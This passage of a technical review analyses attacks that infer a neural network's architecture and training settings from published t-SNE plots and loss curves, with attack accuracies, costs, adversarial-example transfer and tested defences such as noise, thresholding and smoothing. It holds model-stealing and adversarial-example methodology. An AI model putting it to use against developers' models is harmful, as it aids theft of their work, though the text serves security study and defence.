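A larger batch can produce the same drop. Raising the batch size from 64 to 640 while keeping the learning rate at 0.1 also gives a floor of about 0.00004, and the loss approaches it at almost the same speed per photograph. Someone who sees a late drop can't be sure whether the developer raised the batch size or decayed the learning rate, although decaying the learning rate is much more common.

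Wang and colleagues showed that the learning rate schedule affects loss in a regular way. They fitted their formula to runs with a cosine schedule, which lowers the learning rate along a cosine curve, and used it to predict the losses of runs with a warmup-stable-decay schedule. The average error was between 0.4% and 0.8% for models with 50 to 500 million weights. When they predicted cosine runs from warmup-stable-decay runs instead, it was between 0.2% and 0.5%.

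Such accuracy is encouraging for an attacker, but Wang and colleagues predicted the curve from known settings. An attacker would have to infer the settings from the curve, which is possible only if different settings produce visibly different curves. Nobody appears to have tested how accurately an attack model could infer the schedule from a published plot.

### Models of different sizes

Networks of very different sizes can have loss curves of the same shape. In *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with about 10 to 80 million weights to predict either chess moves or small images piece by piece. They gave each model the amount of training data that made best use of its computation. They subtracted the lowest possible loss from each curve, divided the result by its final value and plotted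 it against the fraction of training completed. The curves for all model sizes coincided.

They explain this with a simplified version of the Chinchilla formula. In suitable units, the loss of a model with $N$ weights after $D$ training tokens is

$$L = E + D^{-\mu} + N^{-\nu}$$

Computation is proportional to $N$ times $D$. Finding the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computation gives the condition $\mu D^{-\mu} = \nu N^{-\nu}$. If $D$ is the full training length that satisfies this condition, then after a fraction $x$ of the run, the loss above $E$, divided by its final value, is

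$$\frac{(xD)^{-\mu} + N^{-\nu}}{D^{-\mu} + N^{-\nu}} = \frac{\nu x^{-\mu} + \mu}{\nu + \mu}$$

The model's size cancels out of the formula. The formula holds for a constant learning rate, but Qiu and colleagues found that the curves for models of different sizes also coincided under other schedules, with a characteristic shape for each schedule. When the learning rate decayed to zero, the curves for different sizes differed less late in training than the curves for runs of the same model with different random starting points. Li, Bu and Xu saw a similar match among four language models with 0.4 to 2 billion weights.

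A loss plot without axes may show an attacker the learning-rate schedule but not the model's size. Removing the axes hides any shift or rescaling of the losses, and stretching each run to the same width hides its length, so two curves that coincide after Qiu and colleagues' normalisation would look the same.

The match between normalised curves depends on good tuning. In another experiment, Qiu and colleagues trained simpler networks of several widths at the same learning rate instead of adjusting it for each width. The curves no longer coincided, even for small networks whose final losses were nearly identical. The shape of a curve can therefore contain evidence of a learning-rate choice that the final loss does not show.

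Zhang and colleagues' attack still identified the architecture from 78.4% of CIFAR-10 plots without axes. Their six architectures differ in design as well as size, and they didn't match the amount of training to each one, so there was no reason for the curves to coincide. ResNet18, ResNet34 and ResNet50 come closest to one design in several sizes. The attack's errors without axes were concentrated on two of these three, but three related architectures are too few to test properly whether networks that differ only in size are harder to tell apart.

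### The part of the curve that theory leaves out

The formulas are least reliable at the start of training, which is the part the attack model seems to attend to. Li, Bu and Xu's formula becomes accurate only after the initial phase. Qiu and colleagues excluded the first billion tokens when fitting their simplified formula, and Wang and colleagues based theirs on the steps after learning rate warmup.

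Most of the language models in these studies began with random weights, whereas Zhang and colleagues' image classifiers began, where possible, with weights pretrained on ImageNet. The curves for the classifiers' first two passes through the data therefore mostly show a pretrained network adapting to new images. How quickly it adapts could depend on what each architecture learned from ImageNet, which would help the attack recognise the architecture. Early curves from networks trained from random weights would look different, and an attack model trained only on curves from pretrained networks might draw the wrong inferences from them.

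## What the attacker must have, and what the result is worth

The attacker needs shadow models, data like the target's, and plots drawn the same way as the developer's. Zhang and colleagues measured how much accuracy the attack loses when one of these is scarce or wrong, but only for t-SNE plots. Most of their tests infer the architecture of SVHN classifiers, where random guessing is right 16.7% of the time and the full attack is right 74.1% of the time.

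### The number of shadow models

With 5% of the 2,250 shadow models (about 112, or roughly two for each of the 48 combinations of settings), the attack still reached 50.2%. With half of the shadow models, it came within four percentage points of its result with the full set.

Returns therefore diminish quickly. The first 112 shadow models raised accuracy by more than 33 points over guessing, while the last 1,125 added less than four points. In Oh and colleagues' query attack on digit classifiers, accuracy also rose more and more slowly as the number of example classifiers grew from 100 to 5,000, though it had not levelled off at 5,000.

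### Data like the target's

Using the wrong data lowers accuracy far more. When Zhang and colleagues trained the attack model on plots from CIFAR-10 networks (photographs of animals and vehicles) and tested it on plots from SVHN networks (house numbers), accuracy fell to 22.9%. With 750 targets, this is about four and a half standard errors above chance, so something does carry over between the datasets, but it is of very little use to an attacker. The minimum leakage given by Fano's inequality falls from 1.16 bits to 0.02.

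They then continued training the CIFAR-10 attack model on plots from a small number of SVHN shadow models. The table compares this with an attack model that had never seen the CIFAR-10 plots:

| SVHN shadow models | Without CIFAR-10 plots | With CIFAR-10 plots first |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22.9% |
| 5% (about 112) | 50.2% | 60.3% |
| 15% (about 337) | – | 64.9% |
| 25% (about 562) | 67.0% | 67.3% |
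| All 2,250 | 74.1% | – |

The CIFAR-10 plots give the attacker an advantage of about 10 points at 5% and almost none at 25%. The attacker first has to train thousands of CIFAR-10 networks, so using these plots makes sense mainly for someone who already has an attack model from an earlier target.

Zhang and colleagues overstate these results when they conclude that the attack transfers easily to other data. Fine-tuning reduces the number of shadow models the attacker needs, but the attacker still needs suitable data. Each of the 112 SVHN shadow models trained on 20,000 pictures of house numbers, and an attacker without such pictures gets only 22.9%.

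Most real attackers would be somewhere in between. In the main experiments, the shadow and target models trained on different pictures from the same collection, which is about as close a match as an attacker could get. Someone who photographed house numbers in another country would have a looser match, and no test measured how much accuracy they would lose.

One attack model can serve several kinds of data if its training plots cover all of them. A model trained on plots from all three image collections identified the architecture in 73.5% of a mixed set of plots. Zhang and colleagues see no deterioration in this result, though the three separate attack models averaged 75.4%. Training on two collections and testing on the third would be more informative, but they don't report such a test.

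*DREAM* tested query attacks on classifiers trained on photographs, cartoons or sketches of the same seven kinds of object. An ordinary query attack inferred nine settings with an average accuracy of about 80% when its example models had trained on the same style as the target. When they hadn't, accuracy fell to about 40%, roughly the same as guessing (39.8%). The method in *DREAM* learns features common to several styles. After training on 5,000 example models for each of two styles, it reached 49% to 52% on the third. If the same pattern holds for plots, an attacker without matching data could recover only a small part of the lost accuracy, and would have to train thousands of example models to do it.

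The amount of training data may matter too. All the standard shadow and target models trained on 20,000 images, but a real developer could use any number. In one of Oh and colleagues' tests, the query attack kept 82% of its advantage over chance when the example classifiers had trained on a quarter of the digit collection and the targets on half or all of it.

The risk seems greater when the attacker infers the batch size from a loss curve. A developer with 40,000 photographs and a batch size of 128 changes the weights 313 times per pass, as does one with 20,000 photographs and a batch size of 64. If the attack model predicts the batch size from how fast the loss falls per pass, as the one-weight calculation suggests, it could easily predict 64 when the true value is 128.

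### The settings of the plot

Zhang and colleagues call the attack robust to changes in density and perplexity. This is true if the attacker knows the target plot's settings and draws the shadow models' plots to match, in which case perplexity barely matters within the normal range. It is not true if the attacker gets the settings wrong:

| Perplexity of the shadow plots | Perplexity of the target plots | Attack accuracy |
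|---|---|---|
| 30 | 5 | 17.3% |
| 30 | 15 | 30.8% |
| 30 | 80 | 47.3% |
| 15 and 30 | 5 | 30.4% |
| 15 and 30 | 80 | 60.8% |
| 5 and 80 | 15 | 48.8% |
| 5 and 80 | 30 | 59.4% |

An attacker who trained on plots with a perplexity of 30 did no better than guessing on plots with a perplexity of 5. Even the best result in the table is 13 points below the 74.1% for matched plots.

The two findings are compatible because the tests measure different things. A matched test shows whether the six architectures still look different from one another at a given perplexity, such as 80. They do, and an attack model trained on plots made at that perplexity can learn the differences. In an unmatched test, the change of perplexity alters every cluster's shape, whatever the architecture. The attack model has learned only what the architectures look like at a perplexity of 30, so it presumably confuses some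 of these changes with differences between architectures.

Training on plots of several densities also makes the attack more accurate on plots denser than any in the training set. An attack model trained only on plots of 2,000 points identified the architecture in 44.1% of plots of 4,000 points. When the training set included plots of 500, 1,000 and 2,000 points, accuracy on the 4,000-point plots rose to 70.4%.

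Training on a variety of settings takes little extra work, because the attacker can plot the same embeddings again with any perplexity or number of points, without training more shadow models. Adding a perplexity of 15 to the shadow plots raised accuracy by about 13 percentage points on target plots with a perplexity of 5 and on those with 80, so covering the whole range would probably help further. The attacker may not need to, since many developers leave the perplexity at the default of 30. The attacker can also count the points easily in a vector file, though less easily in a crowded screenshot.

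Published plots also vary in ways that these tests leave out. Developers choose different marker sizes and image proportions, and different t-SNE programs start from different initial positions. For loss plots, the tests varied only one drawing choice, whether to show the axes. An attacker can imitate whatever is visible in the published plot, but nobody has measured how precise the imitation has to be.

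### Plots compared with queries

A plot generally reveals less about the target model than the model's own outputs do. Zhang and colleagues compared the two by running Oh and colleagues' query attack on their own CIFAR-10 networks, using 100 test photographs as queries. In one version the networks returned the probability of every class, and in the other only the predicted label.

| Setting | t-SNE plot | Queries, probabilities | Queries, labels only |
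|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 77.1% | 93.8% | 67.4% |
| Fixed | 92.8% | 99.7% | 98.1% |

The attack using the plot did better in only one of the four comparisons, which was against the label-only attack in the mixed setting. This result is still useful because the mixed setting is the realistic one and some services return only labels.

An attacker could do better than 67.4% with labels, because the 100 photographs were chosen at random and Oh and colleagues showed that specially designed images work much better. In their digit experiments, labels gave an average accuracy of 52.7% with one image designed for each hyperparameter, up from 39.5% with 100 ordinary images. They also found that hiding the probabilities does little good if the service still ranks the classes, since accuracy then fell by less than four points.

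Both attacks need shadow models, so using a plot saves the attacker no computing time. Its advantage is that the attacker doesn't need access to the model.

### Better adversarial examples

Zhang and colleagues tested the value of the stolen hyperparameters only by using them to design adversarial examples. They inferred the architecture, optimiser and batch size of each SVHN target from its t-SNE plot, then picked a shadow model with those settings as a surrogate for the target. They altered 1,300 test images to fool the surrogate and counted how many the target misclassified.

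They altered the images with the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step. For an image $x$ and a loss $L$, the altered image is

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x L)$$

Every pixel value moves up or down by $\varepsilon$, whichever direction increases the surrogate's loss. A larger $\varepsilon$ fools more models but is easier for a person to notice. The table gives the share of images that the target misclassified:

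| Model used to design the changes | $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | $\varepsilon = 0.2$ | $\varepsilon = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow model picked at random | 50.6 ± 9.2% | 61.3 ± 7.8% | 68.5 ± 6.9% |
| Shadow model with the inferred settings | 54.1 ± 6.5% | 64.8 ± 6.0% | 71.5 ± 5.9% |
| The target itself | 61.6 ± 4.9% | 71.9 ± 6.1% | 77.4 ± 6.4% |

The inferred settings added 3.0 to 3.5 points, about a third of what the attacker would gain from having the target itself. The spreads are much wider than this gain. If they are standard deviations over ten independent runs, the gain is about one standard error at each value of $\varepsilon$, so it could be due to chance. The gain is similar across the three columns, but that is weak evidence that it is real if all three used the same targets and surrogates.

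Some of the surrogates would have had the wrong settings, so perfect inference might have helped more. If errors in the three guesses were independent, all three would be right about 41% of the time (0.741 × 0.974 × 0.574), compared with 2% for a random shadow model.

Oh and colleagues' results suggest that inferring the target's architecture family more accurately would not have helped much more. They attacked 19 public classifiers of ImageNet photographs from five architecture families. Adversarial examples designed using models from a mixture of families made the target misclassify 82.2% of images. This rose to 85.7% when they first inferred the target's family from queries and used only models from that family, and to 86.2% when they used the true family. Better inference could therefore have added at most half a percentage point. The classifiers got about 31% of the images wrong even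 without any changes.

The averages combine families with very different results. For ResNet targets, designing the examples on other ResNets raised misclassification from 75% to 87%. For SqueezeNet, a family of very small networks, the mixture worked better, causing 70% misclassification compared with 64%.

Oh and colleagues' use of a mixture points to a weakness in Zhang and colleagues' comparison, which uses a single random shadow model as its baseline. An attacker who has trained 2,250 shadow models could design each adversarial example to fool many of them at once. Using the inferred settings might not improve on that stronger baseline.

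Zimmer and Karame (2025), in *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, show how strong such a mixture can be. They designed adversarial examples on ten models with various architectures and ordinary training settings, changing each pixel by at most 8/255 of the brightness range. If Zhang and colleagues' pixel values run from 0 to 1, even their smallest change was three times as large. A ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 with the usual learning rate of 0.1 misclassified almost all of the examples, so an attacker would not have needed to infer its settings.

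The target became more resistant when Zimmer and Karame trained it with a learning rate of 0.0001. It resisted about 48% of the adversarial examples, but its accuracy on unaltered images fell from 95% to 83%. Hyperparameters can therefore strongly affect whether adversarial examples succeed, but the important one here was the learning rate, which the attack on plots has never been used to infer. All ten surrogates had default settings, so the experiment did not test whether a surrogate with the same low learning rate would have fooled the target more often.

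### Copying a model or checking a paper

Knowing the architecture seems more valuable to someone who wants to copy a model's behaviour. *DREAM* reports a test on a digit classifier with 86.4% accuracy. A copy trained on its answers reached 45.9% with a random architecture, 62.8% with an architecture inferred from queries and 68.5% with the true one. Inferring the architecture therefore gave about three quarters of the gain from knowing it. The result covers only one image dataset and has no measure of spread. This kind of copying requires queries anyway, and an attacker who can see full probabilities would do better to infer the architecture from those than from a plot.

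A thief might instead want good settings for training a new model. Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues (*(A)iSpy*, 2026) estimated what such settings are worth by fine-tuning five language models with 82 million to 7 billion weights on various texts. In all 19 combinations of model and text, the model predicted better with the best settings from a search than with what they call default settings. In the most extreme case, a 7-billion-weight LLaMA-2 model gave the correct token a geometric mean probability of 9% with the tuned settings and 0.3% with the default ones.

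The comparison exaggerates the value of tuning, because practitioners would not normally start from the "default" settings it used. Rahaman and colleagues could find no standard defaults, so they drew these settings at random from the search grid. In 17 of the 19 cases, training with them left the model worse than no fine-tuning. The LLaMA-2 model, for example, started at 4%. A competent developer would notice this and try other settings, so the real alternative to stealing the settings is an ordinary search.

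Rahaman and colleagues also estimated how long a search would take. Their grid has 2,496 combinations of learning rate, optimiser, batch size and two other settings. Trying all of them for 700 training steps each would take two graphics processors 12 hours for the smallest model and 485 hours for the largest. The grid includes three optimisers and four batch sizes, so an attacker who already knew which optimiser and batch size were used would have only 208 combinations to try, which would take about 40 hours for the largest model.

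On these numbers, a plot that revealed the optimiser and batch size could save the attacker more than 400 hours. But the attacker has to train shadow models to read the plot, and training them is itself a hyperparameter search. If the attacker trains 112 networks with random settings, there is a 99.7% chance that at least one network's settings are among the best 5%. The attacker could use the settings of the best network and ignore the plot.

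Copying a competitor's settings is the most obvious motive for the attack, but a weak one. An attacker could spread the effort of building an attack model by using it on many targets, but it works well only on targets with similar data, and settings that suit one of those would probably suit the others. The attack is more useful to someone who needs to know which settings the developer actually used, such as an auditor checking a paper.

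Even an auditor would face many false alarms. Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 papers misstate which of the six architectures they used, and the auditor flags every paper where the architecture inferred from the t-SNE plot differs from the one stated in the text. At 77.1% accuracy, the auditor would catch about 48 of the 50 but also flag about 218 honest papers, so 82% of the flags would be wrong. An auditor could use the method to choose which papers to examine first, but a mismatch alone would be weak evidence of misreporting.

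### The cost for larger models

If the shadow models are as large as the target and train for as long, each one takes as much computing as the target did. Going by the SVHN results, reaching 50% accuracy would take 112 times the target's computing, and the full attack 2,250 times. That is feasible for small image classifiers. But if a company spent a tenth of its yearly computing budget on one language model, a rival would need more than eleven times the company's whole yearly budget to train 112 like it.

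Oh and colleagues ran into this problem with much smaller models. Each of their digit classifiers took about five minutes to train, and 10,000 of them took 40 days of processor time. Training 10,000 ImageNet classifiers would have been "computationally prohibitive", so they used the 19 public ones. They still inferred the architecture family from the answers to 100 queries with 90.4% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing.

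Public models could replace some shadow models in the attack on plots too, if their developers state the hyperparameters and release either the training losses or the weights. But public models don't have random combinations of settings. If most public models from one family use the same optimiser, an attack model may learn to recognise the family instead of the optimiser.

Fine-tuned models are a more practical target, because fine-tuning takes much less computation than training from scratch. At the speed Rahaman and colleagues measured, 700 steps on the 7-billion-weight LLaMA-2 model take one processor about 23 minutes. An attacker could fine-tune 112 shadow models on that processor in under two days, and 2,250 in about five weeks. The figure of 112 comes from t-SNE plots of image classifiers, so it is unknown whether that many would be enough here.

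The attacker might also get by with shadow models much smaller than the target. Qiu and colleagues found that well-tuned transformers of different sizes have loss curves of the same shape, which gives some reason to think small shadow models would work, at least for inferring settings that affect the shape, such as the learning-rate schedule. Nobody appears to have published a test of the attack on a large language model, with shadow models of any size.

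## Defences for embedding plots

A developer who wants to publish a t-SNE plot without revealing how she built the network can alter the embeddings before running t-SNE, or run t-SNE normally and then alter the coordinates of the finished points. Zhang and colleagues tried three operations. Rounding reduces the precision of every number. Thresholding keeps the largest values in each embedding and sets the others to zero. Noising adds a random number drawn from a normal distribution to every value. Thresholding makes no sense for finished points, which have only two coordinates each, so there are five defences, three for embeddings and two for finished points.

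They tested all five on SVHN classifiers, with the architecture as the secret, so guessing would be right 16.7% of the time.

### Measuring what the defence costs

A defence is useful only if the plot still shows readers what it was meant to show. Zhang and colleagues measured this with nearest-neighbour accuracy, the share of points whose true class matches the most common class among their $k$ nearest points in the plot. The accuracy was 89.1% for the undefended plots. Zhang and colleagues don't state $k$.

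This measure depends only on the classes of a point's neighbours. If a cluster contains only pictures of the digit 7, the developer could shuffle all its points without changing the score, even if that mixed sevens that have a crossbar with sevens that don't. The measure also doesn't capture how the plot looks, so Zhang and colleagues compared the plots by eye as well.

Qiao, Ma and Fan (2025), in *Federated t-SNE and UMAP for Distributed Data Visualization*, measured both kinds of damage. Their method draws one t-SNE plot from data held by several organisations that don't want to share it, and an optional version adds noise for privacy. On FashionMNIST, with data spread evenly over ten organisations and $k$ set to 1, the noise lowered nearest-neighbour accuracy from 74.7% to 72.0%. Neighbour preservation, which normally means the share of nearest neighbours in the original data that are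 still nearest neighbours in the plot, fell from 12.5% to 7.2%, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed most of the damage.

### Results against an unprepared attacker

The first tests used an attack model trained only on undefended plots. Noise levels are percentages of the standard deviation of the values being altered.

| Defence | Attack accuracy | Nearest-neighbour accuracy | Looks normal |
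|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.1% | 89.1% | Yes |
| Embeddings rounded to one decimal place | 70.2% | 89.1% | Yes |
| Embeddings rounded to integers | 69.4% | 89.1% | Yes |
| Top 75% of embedding values kept | 43.3% | 88.6% | Yes |
| Top 60% of embedding values kept | 33.9% | 88.1% | Yes |
| Embedding noise, 50% | 55.2% | 88.7% | Yes |
| Embedding noise, 100% | 36.6% | 88.3% | No |
| Coordinates rounded to integers | 67.2% | 88.9% | No |
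| Coordinates rounded to even integers | 41.0% | 88.9% | No |
| Coordinate noise, 2% | 59.3% | 89.1% | Yes |
| Coordinate noise, 5% | 37.8% | 89.0% | Yes |

Zhang and colleagues identified thresholding and coordinate noise as the two effective defences. Nearest-neighbour accuracy barely distinguishes the defences, since the values span only one percentage point. They ruled some out solely by inspecting the plots by eye. Rounding the coordinates arranges the points in a visible grid, even when rounding to integers, which offers almost no protection. The stronger embedding noise visibly spreads the clusters out.

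A rough calculation shows why 5% coordinate noise hardly affects nearest-neighbour accuracy. If 2,000 points were scattered evenly over a square 300 pixels wide, each coordinate would have a standard deviation of about 87 pixels, so the noise would move a typical point about 5 pixels. That is more than the average distance to the nearest neighbour, 3 or 4 pixels, but far less than the width of each of ten equal clusters, about 95 pixels. The noise therefore rearranges neighbouring points but leaves nearly all of them in the right cluster.

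Embedding noise is less efficient, because much of it cancels out. Suppose each embedding has $d$ numbers and the noise $e_i$ on embedding $h_i$ has standard deviation $\tau$. The average squared distance between two noisy embeddings is then

$$\|h_i - h_j\|^2 + 2d\tau^2$$

On average, the noise adds the same amount to the squared distance between every pair of embeddings. Adding a constant to every squared distance multiplies all of a photograph's closeness scores $w_{ij}$ by the same factor, which cancels when t-SNE turns the scores into shares. Only the random variation around the average can change the plot. For ResNet18, where $d$ is 512, the term $\|e_i - e_j\|^2$ averages $1{,}024\tau^2$ but has a standard deviation of only $64\tau^2$. Another random term grows with the distance between the original embeddings, so the noise does eventually change the plot, but the developer has to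 add a lot of it. Rounding errors in the embeddings probably cancel in much the same way.

### Unfamiliar plots

Some of these defences may have worked only because their plots differed from the ones the attack model was trained on, as did plots with a different perplexity setting. Rounding, which places the points on a grid, is a likely example. If the coordinates run from −50 to 50, which is roughly typical for a t-SNE plot of this size, rounding to even integers moves the points about as far, on average, as 2% noise does. Yet the attack scored 41.0% on the rounded plots and 59.3% on the noisy ones. If the assumed range is about right, the difference comes from the grid itself, which an attack model could be trained to handle.

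### An attacker who knows the defence

An adaptive attacker knows which defences the developer might use and trains on defended plots. Zhang and colleagues trained one attack model on undefended plots, plots with the top 60% of embedding values kept, and plots with 5% coordinate noise. They then compared it with the original attack model:

| Target plots | Original attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
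| Undefended | 74.1% | 72.5% |
| Top 60% of embedding values kept | 36.5% | 83.4% |
| Top 75% of embedding values kept | 47.1% | 65.6% |
| Coordinate noise, 5% | 41.1% | 66.7% |
| Coordinate noise, 2% | 59.1% | 67.7% |

Adding 5% coordinate noise lowers this attacker's accuracy by about six percentage points. Thresholding to the top 60% instead raises the attacker's accuracy by 11 points compared with an undefended plot. With 750 targets, the standard error of that difference is at most about two points, so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance.

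The adaptive attack model reached 65.6% and 67.7% on the two weaker versions of the defences without training on them, so an attacker doesn't need to know the exact setting. An attacker who did know it could presumably score higher.

Adapting to a defence also takes little extra work, because the attacker can reuse the same shadow models. For coordinate noise, they don't even need to run t-SNE again. Keeping the defence secret would not help much against an attacker who trains on every plausible defence, and readers of a research paper would normally expect to be told that the points had been moved.

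Cutting the plot to 200 points is a stronger defence than adding 5% noise, but it also makes the plot worse. A matched attack scored 55.2% on the 200-point plots.

Zhang and colleagues did not test an adaptive attacker against two of the more disruptive defences: rounding coordinates to even integers and adding heavy embedding noise. They also did not test any of the defences against attacks that infer the optimiser or batch size.

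### Small mismatches in the figures

The original attack's scores differ between the two tables because Zhang and colleagues report two sets of scores. These are 33.9% and 36.5% for the top 60% of values, and 37.8% and 41.1% for 5% coordinate noise. The two sets may come from separate sets of runs. Their text gives a third figure for 5% coordinate noise, 36.6%, which looks like a copying error because it is the table's result for heavy embedding noise.

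These discrepancies don't affect the conclusion, since adapting raised accuracy on thresholded plots by 47 to 50 points whichever baseline is right. Settling them would probably require writing some code, because the study's public repository, *plot steal*, lists five scripts for training models, drawing plots and running the attacks, but none named for the defences.

### What noise can and cannot do

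A theorem called the data-processing inequality explains why the two defences behave so differently. Write $I(X;Y)$ for the mutual information between $X$ and $Y$, which is the leakage in bits when $X$ is the plot and $Y$ is the architecture. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the theorem in this form, for any function $t$:

$$I(t(X);Y) \leq I(X;Y)$$

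Processing the plot therefore cannot add information about the architecture. A plot with coordinate noise leaks at most as much as the original, because the developer computes it from the finished plot and random numbers drawn independently of the architecture.

This limit applies to a single noisy plot. If the developer draws the figure separately for a preprint, a talk and a journal, adding fresh noise each time, an attacker with the vector files could match the points by their order in each file and average their positions. Averaging four versions would cut 5% noise to 2.5%. She can avoid this by using the same noisy coordinates in every version.

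The theorem gives no such guarantee for thresholding, because the developer makes the thresholded plot by changing the embeddings and running t-SNE again, not by computing it from the original plot. Neither plot can leak more than the full embeddings do, but either could leak more than the other.

Removing data can make a summary more revealing. Suppose an embedding has two numbers and the published summary gives only their sum. The first number is 2 for one architecture and 3 for the other, and the second is 0 or 1 at random. A sum of 2 or 4 identifies the architecture, but a sum of 3 could come from either, so the best possible attacker is right 75% of the time. If the developer sets the smaller number to zero before adding, the sum is always 2 for one architecture and 3 for the other, and the attacker is always right. The inequality still holds, because the original pair of numbers already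 identified the architecture, even though the first summary partly hid it.

### Why thresholding might leave a mark

Zhang and colleagues don't explain the 83.4%, but zeros in the embeddings may be the cause. They found that more than half of the embedding values in their CIFAR-10 networks were already zero, even with SGD. If the rest are positive, keeping the top 60% of values keeps every non-zero value, so the embeddings don't change. Thresholding at this level alters only embeddings with fewer than 40% zeros, or with negative values.

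The defence must have altered many embeddings on SVHN, since it halved the original attack's accuracy. If some architectures produce many zeros and others few, the defence would distort only the second group's plots, and the distortion would be a new clue to the architecture. MobileNetV3 is a likely candidate for the second group, because its activation function turns some negative inputs into small negative outputs where ReLU would give zero. This remains a guess without zero counts for SVHN, but they would be easy to collect for each architecture.

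Based on the same counts, thresholding would probably be a poor way to hide the optimiser on CIFAR-10. Embeddings from networks trained with Adam had 68.6% zeros, so keeping the top 60% of values would leave typical embeddings from both optimisers unchanged. To give both the same share of zeros, a developer would have to keep only about the top 31%, and nobody has tested what that would do to the plot.

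### Information and accuracy

The data-processing inequality limits how much information a plot contains, which is different from how accurately a particular classifier can read it. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. A reader with unlimited computing power could recover the plain text, so by the standard definition the encrypted message contains just as much information. In practice, nobody can use that information until they decrypt the message.

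To capture this, they define the information that a limited family of predictors $\mathcal{V}$ can use:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

Here $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$ is the lowest average loss that any predictor in the family can reach when it sees $X$, and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing)$ is the lowest it can reach without seeing $X$. The loss is the same negative logarithm that the image classifiers use. Processing $X$ can raise the $\mathcal{V}$-information. *Data Checklist* (2024) likewise notes that features programmers extract from text add no information but can make the existing information easier to use.

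A shortage of training examples has a similar effect. *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?* (Turgeman, 2025) considers two-class problems and a classifier that approaches the best possible one as it learns from more examples. It proves that, for any finite number of examples, some form of processing improves this classifier's accuracy. No processing can help the best possible classifier, which knows the true probabilities.

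So the theorem doesn't rule out an attack that does better on noisy plots than on clean ones, although the measured attacks did worse on noisy plots. For the same reason, the 83.4% result doesn't prove that thresholded plots contain more information than the originals. The originals might contain just as much information, but in a form that a ResNet18 trained on 2,250 examples can't use.

Training more shadow models would probably not close the gap by itself. Even if each further doubling added four points on undefended plots, more than the last doubling did, the attacker would need about 11,000 shadow models to get from 74.1% to 83.4%. A different kind of attack model might need fewer. The distinction hardly matters to the developer, because a thresholded plot that is easier for an attacker to read is a problem whatever the original contained.

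### Why differential privacy does not hide the architecture

Researchers have developed versions of t-SNE with a formal privacy guarantee, but it protects a different secret. A procedure $M$ is differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and any set of outputs $S$,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \leq e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

When $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are small, nobody can tell much from the output about whether a particular record was in the data. That is the right thing to protect in a plot of hospital patients.

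Qiao and colleagues prove guarantees of this kind for their shared t-SNE plots. In one version, each organisation adds noise to its own data. If $R$ is the length of the longest record, meaning its distance from zero, the noise needs a standard deviation of at least

$$\sigma = \frac{2cR}{\varepsilon}, \qquad c^2 > 2\ln\frac{1.25}{\delta}$$

(The theorem as printed has $\delta$ in place of $\sigma$, apparently a misprint.) For $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.00001$, $\sigma$ is about 9.7 times $R$. For ResNet18's embeddings, the noise would be more than 200 times the standard deviation of the embedding values, although noise equal to one standard deviation already spread the clusters visibly. Qiao and colleagues' second version instead adds noise to the updates that the organisations exchange. In their experiments, they set that noise equal to the updates' standard deviation and did not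 derive it from a chosen $\varepsilon$.

Neither guarantee covers hyperparameters. Differential privacy is defined by comparing datasets that differ in one record, but all 2,000 photographs in a plot pass through the same network. Removing one leaves 1,999 whose embeddings can still reveal the architecture. Changing the architecture changes every embedding, and the guarantee weakens as more records change. An $\varepsilon$ of 1 for one photograph becomes 2,000 for all of them, which is too loose a bound to be useful.

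It is similarly hard to hide facts about a whole training set by protecting individual records. *Lessons Learned* (2022) describes t-SNE plots in which each point is a trained model, placed according to its weights. A single threshold on such a plot was enough to distinguish which of two properties a model's training data had, with 86.7% accuracy for digit classifiers and 72.0% for models trained on faces. For models trained on census data, the plot didn't separate the two groups.

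A guarantee for the architecture would have to compare architectures directly. For any two candidates $a$ and $b$, and any set of plots $S$, it would require

$$\Pr[\text{plot} \in S \mid a] \leq e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[\text{plot} \in S \mid b]$$

With six equally likely candidates, no attacker, even an adaptive one, could then be right more often than $1/(1 + 5e^{-\varepsilon})$, which is 35% for $\varepsilon = 1$. The adaptive attack was right 66.7% of the time on plots with 5% coordinate noise, so that much noise can't meet the guarantee for any $\varepsilon$ below about 2.3. Nobody appears to have built a version of t-SNE with such a guarantee, or measured how much noise it would take.

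## Defences for loss curves: noise and smoothing

A loss curve is easier to disguise than a t-SNE plot, because the developer only has to change a list of numbers before plotting them. Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of doing this. The attacker again tried to infer the architecture of SVHN classifiers, with a chance level of 16.7%.

The simplest defence adds random Gaussian noise, the kind also used on the t-SNE plots, to every recorded loss. The noise's standard deviation equals the average standard deviation of the loss values.

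The other two smooth the curve. TensorBoard smoothing takes its name from a popular program for monitoring training runs. Write $L_t$ for the loss at record $t$ and $L^*_t$ for the value the developer plots. Zhang and colleagues' formula mixes each loss with the one before it:

$$L^*_t = wL_{t-1} + (1-w)L_t$$

They set the weight $w$ to 0.2, so 80% of each plotted value comes from the current loss.

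A sliding window replaces each loss with the average of that loss and the ones just after it. The printed formula contains a misprint: the sum starts at the first loss of the whole run, and one letter stands for both the counter and the number of values. The accompanying description implies

$$L^*_t = \frac{1}{m_t}\sum_{j=t}^{\min(t+s,\,T)} L_j$$

where $s$ is the window size, $T$ is the last record and $m_t$ is the number of losses in the sum. With their window size of 2, each plotted value averages three losses, except at the end of the run, where fewer remain.

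### TensorBoard's own formula

TensorBoard smooths slightly differently. It mixes each new loss with the previous smoothed value instead of the previous raw loss, according to code quoted in the bug report *Tensorboard smoothing is biased to initial values* (alexirpan, 2017). Every earlier loss therefore keeps some influence, which shrinks by a factor of $w$ at each record.

The bug concerned the first loss, which counted for too much. At a weight of 0.95, it had 19 times the influence of the second. TensorBoard's developers later corrected this. Weights & Biases, a company whose software also draws training plots, gives sample code that matches the corrected version:

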